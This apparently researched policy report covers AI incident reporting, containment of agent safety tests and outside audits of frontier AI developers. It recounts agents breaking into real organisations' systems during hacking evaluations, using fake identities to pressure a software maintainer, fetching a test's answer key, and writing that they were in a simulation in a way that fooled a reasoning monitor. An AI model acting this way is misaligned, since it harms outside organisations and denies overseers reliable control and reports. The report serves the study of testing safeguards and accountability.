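| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the incident while reviewing old training and test runs. |
| 10 September, 2.42 am | OpenAI emails a Services Australia address meant for security tip-offs from the public. |
| 11 September, 2.12 pm | Staff notice the email in a daily check of the inbox. |
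| 15 September | The agency confirms the flaw, tells the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's digital intelligence agency, and takes the website offline. |
| 17 September | The responsible minister's senior advisers get a briefing. |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the breach. |

OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent read patients' records. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at a parliamentary hearing in October that Australia might never have discovered the breach without the company's email.

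The website stayed online for 88 days after the break-in. Up to 54 days passed before OpenAI documented the incident, another 29 before the email, and five more before Services Australia took the website down. These three delays need different remedies.

Better detection would shorten the first part of the delay, since no reporting rule can make a company disclose something it hasn't noticed. OpenAI found the Medicare breach only because the Hugging Face attack prompted it to look back through old runs. It now monitors models in training in real time, Kwon told the hearing, and it warned the state of New South Wales about another break-in within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. Near-miss reports about the agents' behaviour in May might also have prompted the review sooner.

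A legal deadline would have shortened the 29-day delay the most. If OpenAI had been required to notify Services Australia within 72 hours, the agency would have heard by 15 August, 26 days earlier. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, Kwon said the company had waited to understand more of the facts, and had learned that "it is better to inform even with partial information". NIS2 addresses this problem by requiring a short warning first and the details later.

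Neither SB 53 nor the EU rules would have ensured that the affected organisation was notified, because reports under them go to authorities in their own jurisdictions and mostly concern more serious harm. Australia is considering mandatory reporting of AI-related cyber incidents, which OpenAI says it would welcome. To help victims, such a law would have to require notice to the affected organisation as well as to a regulator.

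The last five days show the need for a known contact. OpenAI's message sat unread in a public inbox for about 36 hours, and security staff at first rated the incident as low impact. An AI incident desk with someone on duty could have checked the message and told the relevant agencies the same day. Australia's AI Safety Institute might have been able to do this, but nobody told it about the incident for nine days.

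A broader outside investigation might also have revealed the Medicare breach. METR and Redwood returned to OpenAI on 15 August, at least three days after the security team had documented the breach. Because the agreed scope excluded other incidents, OpenAI had no obligation to mention it.

The Medicare breach was one of many. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations worldwide about security incidents involving its agents, and has said it spends over $500,000 a day to have AI models search old records for more incidents. A regulator that had received each report as it came in could have seen much sooner that the problem was recurring.

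### Why people keep quiet

Liability gives companies a reason to write down as little as possible about incidents. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November over what the state's attorney general called a "loss of control", citing the Hugging Face incident as one of 80. But if companies got the immunity that pilots get for reporting incidents, a developer could ignore alerts for weeks and escape punishment by filing a form. A law modelled on the NTSB's rule seems a better starting point. It could keep incident reports out of damages cases while still letting victims prove what happened from the underlying records.

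Antitrust law makes competitors cautious about meeting to discuss their products, because a conversation about a dangerous model can easily turn to when each company plans to release its next one. The 2015 US law on sharing cyber threats reduces the legal risk of sharing information about stolen passwords and attackers' addresses, but it probably doesn't cover a report that a model has learned to deceive its monitors. A neutral centre could reduce the antitrust risk by accepting only facts about an incident and its repair, not prices or release plans.

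Commercial secrecy limits what even willing companies disclose. The investigators' private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed them to publish 30. Removing names also protects AI companies less than it protects pilots. There are so few frontier developers that readers would soon have traced an anonymous report about 1,200 cooperating agents to OpenAI. An AI version of the aviation reporting system would need to publish less detail or combine several reports before release.

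Governments also fear leaks. In September Australian officials worried that OpenAI might announce the Medicare breach before ministers were ready. Garrett McDonald, the chief information security officer at Services Australia, said he would ask the company not to publish anything without mutual agreement. A short delay can be justified while staff repair a flaw, but other organisations may have the same flaw. The problem is harder for the US-China channel, because a warning about an accident could reveal what a country's best models can do.

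Investigators may also hold back in what they report. Wijk and colleagues acknowledged that they had worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. An investigator with a legal right of entry wouldn't depend on being invited.

### Protection for whistleblowers

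If a company stays silent, an employee may be the only person who can report an incident. California's SB 53 protects employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer can't punish them for reporting a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a manager with the power to act. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it.

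SB 53's whistleblower protection has gaps. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. An OpenAI employee raising concerns about Medicare in August would have struggled to meet that threshold, though California's general whistleblower law might have protected a report to a government agency about suspected law-breaking. SB 53 also doesn't protect employees who go to METR or a journalist, which may worry staff after OpenAI's disputed dismissals in October.

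European law goes further in some respects. Since August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act. It protects contractors as well as employees. It also protects people who go public under some conditions, such as when the authorities have failed to act on an earlier report. The AI Office has run a confidential online reporting tool since November 2025.

Developers can protect staff who help outside investigators without waiting for a new law. A company with written rules on what employees may share could also name someone to settle doubtful cases, and promise not to punish anyone who follows the rules.

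## How can testing be kept from causing harm itself?

Safety tests by outsiders caused some of the AI incidents of 2026. To find out whether a model can break into a company's network, a tester gives it hacking tools and usually switches off the filters that would block a customer's hacking requests. One wrong network setting can then let the model attack real companies while it is trying to solve an exercise.

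Testing agents carries the greatest risk because they act on their own, and testers may run them thousands of times on tasks that reward persistence. A chatbot's answers about viruses can cause harm only if a person acts on them, so the laboratory mainly has to keep the transcripts secret.

### The tests run by Irregular

Irregular, a security firm, tests unreleased models for several frontier developers. The tests that went wrong were capture-the-flag challenges against fictional companies. Anthropic told its models they had no internet access, but the test machines were online. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. One fictional company also shared its name with a real website. According to Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, its staff normally check for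 such overlaps but missed this one because the site was little known.

Anthropic began looking for such cases on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face breach. It searched 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. In the most serious case, a model reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. In another, a model published malicious software that ran on 15 outside systems. The two organisations that Anthropic initially reached had not noticed anything.

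In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January. The first search had missed a set of transcripts, and staff discovered the gap in August while gathering records for METR. They then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

Other developers had used Irregular's tests too:

| Developer | What its models did | First public account in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
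| Anthropic | Entered outside systems in four incidents, the earliest in January | 30 July |
| OpenAI | Exploited a real website and used credentials to operate it | 4 August |
| Meta | Exploited a flaw in another organisation's service | Early August |
| Google | Entered the systems of three companies in May | 18 September |

Meta attributed its incident to a misconfiguration by Irregular, according to The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). An unnamed person cited in Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* said the model had also changed the hacked company's internal systems. Google confirmed its case only after a Wall Street Journal report, as Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm* notes. Irregular had told all the affected developers in late July, but Google said it didn't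 need to announce the matter because its safety checks had worked, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026).

Google argued that Gemini had stopped by itself each time. Three stops in three cases are weak evidence, since the true rate of stopping could be as low as 37% with 95% confidence. One of Anthropic's models also stopped its attack when it realised that the target was real, but when Anthropic reran it from earlier points in the same transcript, the model kept attacking in most reruns.

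Anthropic at first called its incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, but changed its assessment after further experiments. When researchers edited Claude Mythos 5's transcript to make it clearer that the systems were real, the model still took offensive actions until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the incidents partly to biased reasoning and recklessness. But it believes they wouldn't have happened if the tests had been isolated as intended, so a laboratory can prevent this kind of harm without waiting for better models.

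Irregular disabled the affected test, reviewed its logs and set up a team to challenge its assumptions about containment. Irregular traces the problem to a single scenario, but Anthropic describes a different fictional scenario for each of its first three incidents. If Anthropic's description is right, removing one scenario would not have been enough.

Anthropic suspended outside cyber tests of its unreleased models. By 31 August it had resumed them under new conditions, which it describes in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

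### The UK institute's runs on the live internet

AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve exercises on simulated networks. AISI gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure the maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

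Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of its 35. These figures don't compare the two models fairly because the runs affected each other. One agent left messages and accounts online that later agents found and used.

The unsanctioned actions began on 25 July. Three days later, AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual data transfers, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. AISI had no dedicated real-time monitoring of the runs. It had also misconfigured some prompts, so agents wrongly concluded that the task had no permitted solution.

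AISI is adding tighter network controls, live monitoring and checks that every task can be solved in the intended way. Its staff will also have to justify internet access each time rather than allow it by default. AISI acknowledged that it had once judged the risk acceptable and had not reconsidered quickly enough as models improved.

On 4 August OpenAI (2026) published a statement on its models' part in the incidents at AISI and Irregular. The company promised to review how it identifies higher-risk outside tests, agrees their scope, and decides on requests for internet access or weaker safeguards. The review would also cover isolation, monitoring, when to stop a test, and how testers report incidents. Developers should settle these matters before giving anyone a model without its usual filters.

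### What a laboratory should show before a run

#### Verified isolation

Anthropic and Irregular both mistakenly thought that the tests were offline, so a laboratory can't rely on what people believe about the settings and has to check them by having someone try to get out. Anthropic asks testers to have the model attempt an escape under close supervision, ideally inside a second sealed environment, and to verify the settings again before every evaluation. By default, the only outside connection should be to the model's own interface. A laboratory should also keep runs separate, since AISI's agents used what agents in earlier runs had left behind.

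The wording of the prompt is a second safeguard. Anthropic now wants testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". If the settings mistakenly allow access, the new wording still forbids the model to use it, while the old wording is false and encourages the model to treat real systems as part of the exercise. Testers should also give the model a way to abort its task. In Anthropic's fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

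#### Live monitoring

Before the incidents, Anthropic generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts after the tests finished. A random sample of 1,000 of the 141,006 runs would have had only about a 4% chance of including any of the six harmful ones. Each run in the incidents involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work, so a live monitor would have had time to catch them.

Monitoring a hacking test is hard because most of what the model is supposed to do looks like an attack. Irregular says that ordinary monitoring tools flag most legitimate actions, and that the incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations. Isolating the test makes monitoring easier, because any attempt to make an outside connection is then a reason for an alarm, whatever the model is doing.

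A monitor also shouldn't rely on the model's own explanation. Anthropic found that one type of monitor, which reads a model's reasoning after a run, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model kept writing that it was in a simulation. The company's new live monitors caught the same behaviour reliably.

#### A named person with the power to stop

Software can end a single run, but a person has to decide whether to stop all the others. That person needs the authority to act without asking the developer, and shouldn't also be responsible for delivering the results on time. Irregular typically has 48 to 72 hours for a set of tests, so stopping for half a day to investigate an alarm could take a quarter of that time. OpenAI's on-call staff decided in June that an alert didn't justify stopping the run that later led to the Hugging Face breach.

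A laboratory should also record who approved the removal of safeguards and why. The Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) asked Meta in a letter how it authorises weaker safeguards during tests.

#### A plan for telling victims

Anthropic identified its first three incidents on 24 July and notified the organisations on 27 July, although it was still trying to reach one of them when it published its report. A plan written beforehand would say whether the developer or the laboratory notifies the organisations, how soon, and who preserves the evidence. It should also cover warnings to other developers. Irregular alerted OpenAI two days after hearing from Anthropic, but AISI told OpenAI what its models had done six days after detecting the incident. Confidentiality clauses should allow a laboratory to warn every client that has used a faulty test.

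#### Agreed liability

Anthropic's published practices for testers don't settle who compensates a victim. A breached company can't easily tell whether the laboratory set up the network wrongly or the developer wrote a misleading prompt. A sensible contract would have the developer pay the victim first, then recover the money from the laboratory if the laboratory was at fault. The laboratory would be responsible for isolation and monitoring, and the developer for accurately describing the model and the safeguards it lacks.

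A laboratory with $2 million in assets can't pay a $20 million claim, so it has little financial reason to prevent losses above $2 million. An insurer that covered losses above that amount could insist on inspecting the test environment, as Hartford did with boilers. But no contract between a developer and a tester can give a model permission to enter a stranger's computer, so both could still face claims or prosecution if it did.

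### Biosafety levels and laboratory accreditation

Biologists match their precautions to the danger of the microbe and of the work they do with it. At biosafety level 1, staff work on an open bench with microbes that don't normally make healthy adults ill. At level 4, for viruses such as Ebola, they wear suits with their own air supply or handle the microbes inside sealed cabinets. Under US guidance, laboratories at the two highest levels should verify their containment before opening and at least once a year afterwards.

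AI laboratories could use similar levels based on a model's abilities, its tools and the safeguards testers have removed. A written quiz about chemistry would need little more than secure storage for the answers. An agent with hacking tools and no filters would need the strictest isolation, and any connection to the live internet would need separate approval.

The comparison has limits. A biologist usually knows which virus they are handling, whereas testers are trying to find out what an AI model can do. They would therefore have to set the containment level by a cautious guess and raise it if early results were worse than expected. Annual verification would also be too rare for AI because a model, unlike a virus, could search for weaknesses in its containment.

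Biosafety levels don't prevent every mistake either. In 2014, scientists at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention sent anthrax samples to colleagues who worked with weaker precautions. The scientists thought they had killed the bacteria but had not adequately checked. Dozens of staff may have been exposed, though none fell ill. Irregular's error was similar in that people relied on a safety condition that nobody had properly checked.

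Accreditation could add an outside check. But ISO/IEC 17025 mainly covers the validity of results, so an accredited laboratory could measure a model's hacking ability accurately in a badly sealed environment. ISO has a separate standard, ISO 35001, for managing biological risks in laboratories. AI testing needs a similar standard, and an accreditation body could use an unannounced drill to check compliance. Its assessors would run a harmless program that tries to connect outside the test environment, then time how long staff take to notice and stop it.

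### What strict rules would cost

A university group with four researchers can't staff a monitoring desk around the clock. If every test required one, only government laboratories and a few large firms could do the work. Matching precautions to levels of risk would help, because small groups could still run low-risk tests without expensive facilities. For the most dangerous tests, they could book time in a shared government laboratory, as biologists without their own level 4 laboratory work in someone else's. The host would have to admit qualified critics as well as partners, or it could end up deciding who gets to test.

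Tight schedules also make it harder to check containment. Anthropic suggests that testers may need to spend a long time practising escapes, because an evaluation can involve thousands of runs. A laboratory with only 48 hours would have to choose between checking its containment and testing the model. It could check the network before the model arrives, but the developer would still have to allow extra time for the model's own escape attempts.

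Irregular argues that cutting off the internet can make tests less realistic, because real attackers use it to find information and tools. A laboratory can provide local copies of some software and web pages, but these will never include everything an attacker might look up. Internet access can also spoil a result. ComplexDiscovery reports that Frontier Security, a US testing firm, left one outside site reachable while testing a Kimi model, and the model used it to get the answer key. A completely sealed test would have been safer and more accurate in that case.

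Sealed tests are less suited to finding out whether a model would knowingly attack a real system. In Anthropic's simulation of part of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. But the newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so the result may not predict what they would do on the real internet.

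Testers could get better evidence by attacking live systems whose owners have agreed to it. Companies already hire human hackers on these terms. Network controls would have to block every address outside the agreed target, and the owner would need to back up any important data, since an agent could delete records as well as read them.

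## What makes companies submit to outside checks?

An outside check takes a developer's time and may reveal something embarrassing, so few companies would seek a demanding one without pressure. That pressure can come from their own public promises, legislators, large customers, insurers or people who sue. These sources differ in which companies they affect and in what a company loses by refusing.

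### Promises and the White House Accord

A public pledge works through reputation, because journalists, employees and competitors can quote it against a company that breaks it. Pledges also take effect quickly, as the first embedded evaluations showed, but the company decides how much of its promise to keep.

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026 with President Trump. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. Trump called it "morally binding", but it has no legal force. A signatory that dismissed its auditor would face criticism and might anger the president, but it would not be fined.

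OpenAI has said that its four assessment agreements support its commitments under the Accord. ITPro reads this as an admission that political pressure forced the company to act, which goes further than OpenAI's statement. Sam Altman had promised embedded evaluators 17 days before the Accord, so the Accord did not create that promise, though it may have made it harder to drop. A better test of the Accord's influence will be whether xAI now names an auditor, since it said in 2025 that it had commissioned no outside tests.

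### What the texts require

| Text | Who is covered | Who may audit | What becomes public | What happens on refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have over $500 million in annual revenue | A competent third party; neither side may have a financial interest in the other | A summary and a redacted report | A fine of up to $1 million, then up to $3 million per violation |
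| California SB 813 | Auditors that want state designation | Auditors that meet criteria due by January 2028 | The criteria | Nothing for a developer, which has no duty to hire one |
| California AB 1405 | Anyone who sells or conducts audits of AI controls needed to comply with California law, from January 2029 | Registered auditors | Auditors' details and procedures, but not their findings | An auditor that breaks the rules can lose its registration |
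| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers, with thresholds close to those in Illinois | No outside audit required | The developer's own framework and reports | Fines for breaking the Act's other duties |
| EU code of practice | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models that sign it | Qualified independent evaluators, with exceptions | Summaries, where needed to manage the risk | Under the AI Act, fines of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
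| White House Accord | Six companies | An external auditor | – | No legal penalty |

#### Illinois

Illinois is the first state to require outside audits of frontier developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The bill passed the Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026), and Governor JB Pritzker signed it in July 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported it, according to the Daily Herald.

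The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to hire an auditor every year from 1 January 2028. The auditor gets all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of whatever the company has published. The company can insist that auditors read these on its premises and take no notes. The auditor must report whether the company has substantially complied, explain any material deviations and assess its internal controls in detail. The company then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

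The audit covers the company's duties to publish and follow a safety framework and to report on its models. Since each company writes its own framework, one with vague thresholds could pass easily. The Act doesn't require the auditor to test a model, and it doesn't mention interviews with staff.

The rules on independence also leave gaps. The company chooses and pays its auditor, as the factories in Gujarat did, although it can't make the fee depend on the result. The Act plainly bars an auditor with shares in the developer. But it doesn't define "financial interest", so it is less clear whether the Act would bar a firm like Accenture, which has a joint business group with Anthropic. State officials can ask for the report but receive a redacted copy, so they may have trouble judging whether a removed passage contained a trade secret or an important finding.

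Illinois's fines are small, so the state is relying on companies not wanting to be known as the one that refused an audit. For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, a $3 million fine is about half an hour's revenue, while the EU's maximum fine would be $1.5 billion. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a moderate audit costs about $1 million, the same as Illinois's maximum fine for a company's first failure to get one.

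#### California and New York

California has so far regulated AI auditors without requiring developers to use them. The state's 2025 frontier AI bill originally required independent audits starting in 2030, but legislators removed the requirement to reduce opposition, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

SB 813 also became milder. The original bill, as Pillsbury describes it, would have given developers a defence against some civil lawsuits if a state-approved private body certified their systems. A later draft would have created a commission to set minimum and advanced standards, the same committee notes. The final law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), has an existing state agency write the criteria for "independent verification organizations". These organisations can charge the companies they assess market rates that don't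 depend on the result, and must report their methods and funding changes to the state every year.

AB 1405 has stricter rules on independence than the Illinois law. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), registered auditors can't take on an audit if a business relationship would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity. They also can't audit their own work, which could be a problem for Apollo Research if an audit covered training methods it had developed with OpenAI. Auditors can't assign anyone to an audit who worked for the company on the same subject in the previous 12 months. An earlier version would also have stopped auditors from joining the audited company for a year afterwards, but the final version bans job talks only during the audit.

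Another useful provision requires auditors to describe any material gaps in their evidence or access. The public may never see that description, because the report goes to the audited company.

The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) cites an official estimate that running the registry would cost $5 million to $10 million a year under an earlier version of the bill. If 50 auditors had to cover that through registration fees, each would pay $100,000 to $200,000 a year, which a large accounting firm could afford more easily than a small nonprofit.

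It makes sense to license auditors before anyone has to hire them, because if the mandate came first, developers would turn to whoever was available. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told MLex (2026) that the two laws are infrastructure for later requirements, and that 2027 will be "the year of the AI audit".

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, does not require an outside audit. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) groups it with laws under which developers mainly assess and disclose their own risks. The Illinois law copies much of the RAISE Act's structure, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), so New York could add an audit requirement without rewriting the rest of its law.

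#### The European code

The EU's code of practice asks signatories to bring in independent evaluators as well as testing their own models. A company can skip the independent evaluation if its model is similar to, and at least as safe as, one that has already been through the process, or if it has searched properly and found no qualified evaluator. As long as only a few hundred people do this work full-time, the second exception could apply often.

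Companies can refuse to sign the EU's code of practice, as Meta did in 2025, but the AI Act still requires them to evaluate their most capable models. Following the code is a convenient way to show that they have done so adequately, and companies that don't sign must show it in some other way.

### California's next proposal, Congress and other countries

In November 2026 California published the advice that Governor Gavin Newsom had commissioned two months earlier. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) summarises a plan for compulsory state standards and independent testing during training, development and deployment. Four outside experts advised on it, including Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University.

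California would license auditors and might assign them to companies, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Assigning them would address a problem METR's Rif Saurous raised in October, when he told California senators that auditors were "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies. Regulators would receive unredacted findings, UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports, so they would see more than regulators in Illinois.

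California's proposal to fund public computing power through a surcharge on audit fees works against the other proposals by making audits more expensive. If the surcharge is a percentage, it will add the most to the bill for the most thorough audits. A levy on developers' revenue would raise the money without taxing audits.

Officials could also order a company to halt a model immediately if there was compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe. The company could challenge the order in court, and officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the danger. This would give California a power similar to the one the US nuclear regulator used at Peach Bottom.

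None of this is law. Legislators could introduce bills from 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly after he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). They will have to decide which companies to cover, since the governor's office refers to all AI companies, while UA.News refers to major developers.

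The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would add testing requirements to federal law. Jefferson Public Radio reported in October that the Republican Jay Obernolte supported it and that the Democrat Ted Lieu had called for a committee vote in September. The bill had not become law. If it did, Illinois could let developers follow the federal rules instead of its own, but only if the federal rules required equivalent independent audits.

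Nearly 30 countries have backed a joint statement calling for independent AI evaluations, according to Finland's foreign ministry. Such a statement can't compel companies to do anything. David Lametti, Canada's ambassador to the United Nations, suggests that mid-sized countries and California could combine their economic influence to persuade the largest developers. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology thinks an international framework will be very hard to build before the United States has its own. He has a point, since most of the companies that would need to open their files to evaluators are American. But the countries could agree on what an evaluation report must contain before their ministries will buy a model.

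### What buyers can demand

A government that requires outside testing of the products it buys can enforce the rule without fines, by buying from a competitor when a company refuses. The closest working example for AI is FedRAMP, the US programme that approves cloud services for federal agencies. The provider typically hires an accredited assessor, which tests the service's security and writes a report for the government. Hundreds of services have been through the programme, and in 2025 Google announced that Gemini in its Workspace software had reached the highest of FedRAMP's main levels.

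FedRAMP is good evidence that companies will accept intrusive checks to gain access to a large customer. It provides little evidence about catastrophic risk, because it examines how well a service protects government data. Agencies could also require an independent report on dangerous capabilities, as they once did for encryption, but suppliers would ignore the requirement if agencies kept granting exceptions for the most popular model.

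Buyers can also use their power to press for fewer restrictions. In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic drop limits on the military use of Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk. A ministry that wants fewer restrictions is poorly placed to protect other people's safety, so a different part of government should probably set the rules on testing.

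### What insurers can price

An insurer can reward an audit with a cheaper policy. Suppose a company that uses AI agents for customer service has a 4% chance each year of a $2 million claim. The insurer would pay an average of $80,000 a year, and would have to charge more than that to cover its costs. If companies that pass an audit have only a 2% chance, the average payment falls to $40,000, and the insurer can offer them a discount of up to $40,000 without losing money. A company would then have a reason to commission any audit that cost less than the discount, even if no law required it.

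The insurer first has to know that the audit halves the risk. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level, it would need a year of claims from about 1,100 audited companies and 1,100 unaudited ones. For a disaster whose annual probability fell from one in 1,000 to one in 2,000, it would need about 47,000 companies in each group, but there are only a dozen or so frontier developers. Even the customer-service figures go out of date when the models change. The calculation also assumes that claims are independent, but one flaw in a popular model could cause claims from thousands of customers at once.

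The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company is trying to start this market before the data exists. Its founders include a former chief operating officer of METR. Its standard for AI agents, AIUC-1, covers data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and effects on society. Companies seeking the certificate undergo an audit of their controls and repeated technical tests, and can use the results to apply for insurance. In early 2026 ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, announced insurance for its agents on this basis.

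Like Hartford Steam Boiler, AIUC combines inspection with insurance, but it has to set its first prices from test results and expert judgement. Showing whether certified agents cause smaller losses will take several years of claims. Until then, a low premium may reflect the insurer's optimism or wish to win customers as much as the agent's safety.

Other insurers avoid the risk. New standard policy wording, available in the United States since January 2026, lets insurers exclude claims arising from generative AI. If many adopt it, companies that want cover will have to go to specialist insurers and accept their inspections. But companies can also go uninsured, so exclusions lead to audits only when a customer or a law requires insurance.

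### Liability and the suit against OpenAI

Someone who is harmed can often win damages by showing that a company failed to take reasonable care, and an outside audit can help the company show that it took such care. Lawsuits have already changed AI products. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI. A week later the company announced parental controls. It was already under public pressure over young users, so the lawsuit may not have been the only cause, but the timing suggests that it sped up the decision.

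The parental controls were not an outside check, and the threat of a lawsuit can discourage companies from seeking one. Suppose an auditor warns a company in May that its agents can reach the internet, and the company does nothing. If the agents attack someone in July, the audit report may be the victim's best evidence. A legal department worried about creating such evidence could commission a narrower audit next time.

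The 2025 draft of California's SB 813 would have removed much of this worry by giving certified developers a legal defence. Developers would have had a strong incentive to seek certification, and an equally strong one to choose a lenient certifier. Under the final version, a court can consider an audit that followed an identified standard but doesn't have to treat it as decisive. This protects developers less, but victims can still argue that the audit was poor.

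In November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI to hold it responsible for cyberattacks that its agents had carried out. He accuses the company of having an internal culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

If the case goes ahead, the state can demand documents and question employees under oath. That could reveal more about how OpenAI made its decisions than any evaluator has been allowed to see. But the case could take years, and by then OpenAI would have long since replaced the models involved. The suit came in the same week as OpenAI's agreements with four assessors, but OpenAI had been finalising contracts since at least October, so the agreements don't show that the suit worked.

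Liability is weakest for the largest harms, because a company can't pay out more than it owns. To win damages, a victim must also trace the harm to a particular model, which is difficult if an attacker used several.

### Could private regulators compete?

Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed a different kind of pressure in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). Governments would decide what results they wanted and license private regulators to achieve them. Companies covered by the scheme would have to buy the services of a licensed regulator but could choose which one.

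A government might require that AI agents leak a customer's data in no more than one in 10,000 conversations. One private regulator might inspect each company's software before release, while another might monitor conversations as they happen. If the second method worked better or cost less, companies would switch to it. Hadfield and Clark think private regulators could keep up with the technology better than a government department can, partly because they could attract investment and specialists.

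Companies that can choose their regulator might choose the most lenient one. Bond issuers did something similar with rating agencies, and medical-device makers could look for an easy certifier anywhere in Europe. To prevent this, Hadfield and Clark argue that the government must regulate the regulators. It would measure results across each regulator's clients and suspend or revoke the licence of any regulator that missed the targets. There would have to be enough regulators for clients to move elsewhere, or the government would hesitate to close one.

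That cure should work for leaked data, because the government can count leaks. A regulator whose clients leaked data in ten of every 10,000 conversations would stand out quickly. It works badly for biological weapons, where a lax regulator and an excellent one would probably both have a record of zero attacks. The government would have to set targets for something it could measure, such as how often safeguards fail against a fixed set of attacks, and rerun some of the tests itself. There are also so few frontier developers that a regulator might have only two clients and be reluctant to offend either.

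California's proposal for licensed auditors resembles this scheme, unsurprisingly given Hadfield's role. Letting the state assign the auditors would remove the reward for leniency, but also the competition that is supposed to produce better methods. The state could keep some of that competition by giving more assignments to auditors whose results held up when someone else repeated the tests.

### Minimum compliance or a show?

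O'Shaughnessy warns that organisations tend to do the minimum when they commission an assessment only because the law requires it. Assessors may then struggle to get the cooperation they need for deeper changes. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, worries more about voluntary tests that companies run to reassure the public without really looking for problems. She thinks strong legal requirements can prevent this.

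Evidence from New York City supports O'Shaughnessy's side. Since July 2023 the city has enforced a law requiring employers that use certain automated hiring tools to get an annual independent bias audit and publish a summary. For *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) checked the websites of 391 employers and found only 18 audit reports. The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law, because it applies only if a tool plays a large enough part in the decision. Employers judge that for themselves, so many could avoid the audit by deciding that they didn't need one.

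The city also did little to find violations. Its officials reviewed 32 companies and identified one possible violation, while state auditors who looked at the same companies in 2025 identified at least 17. The poor result therefore reflects a vague rule and weak enforcement as well as any general tendency to do the minimum. Illinois has avoided a vague rule, since a company can't easily dispute whether its revenue exceeds $500 million, but its enforcement may still be weak.

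Voluntary checks have been useful. Outsiders who examined OpenAI's monitoring system in the summer of 2026 found vulnerabilities that the company then fixed. The engineers' cooperation probably got them further than a legal demand would have. But the agreed scope of the Hugging Face investigation left out the Medicare breach, and a developer with more to hide could choose not to invite anyone.

This strengthens the case for a mandate. A company's goodwill can make an audit deeper, but voluntary audits leave out the companies that don't want one. O'Shaughnessy's warning is mainly a reason to write the requirement carefully. If a law requires only an annual report, companies will produce the report and little more. They have less room for minimal effort if the law specifies the auditor's access, requires companies to disclose refused requests and lets officials see the unredacted findings.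 Of these three provisions, Illinois adopted only the one on auditor access, and only in general terms.
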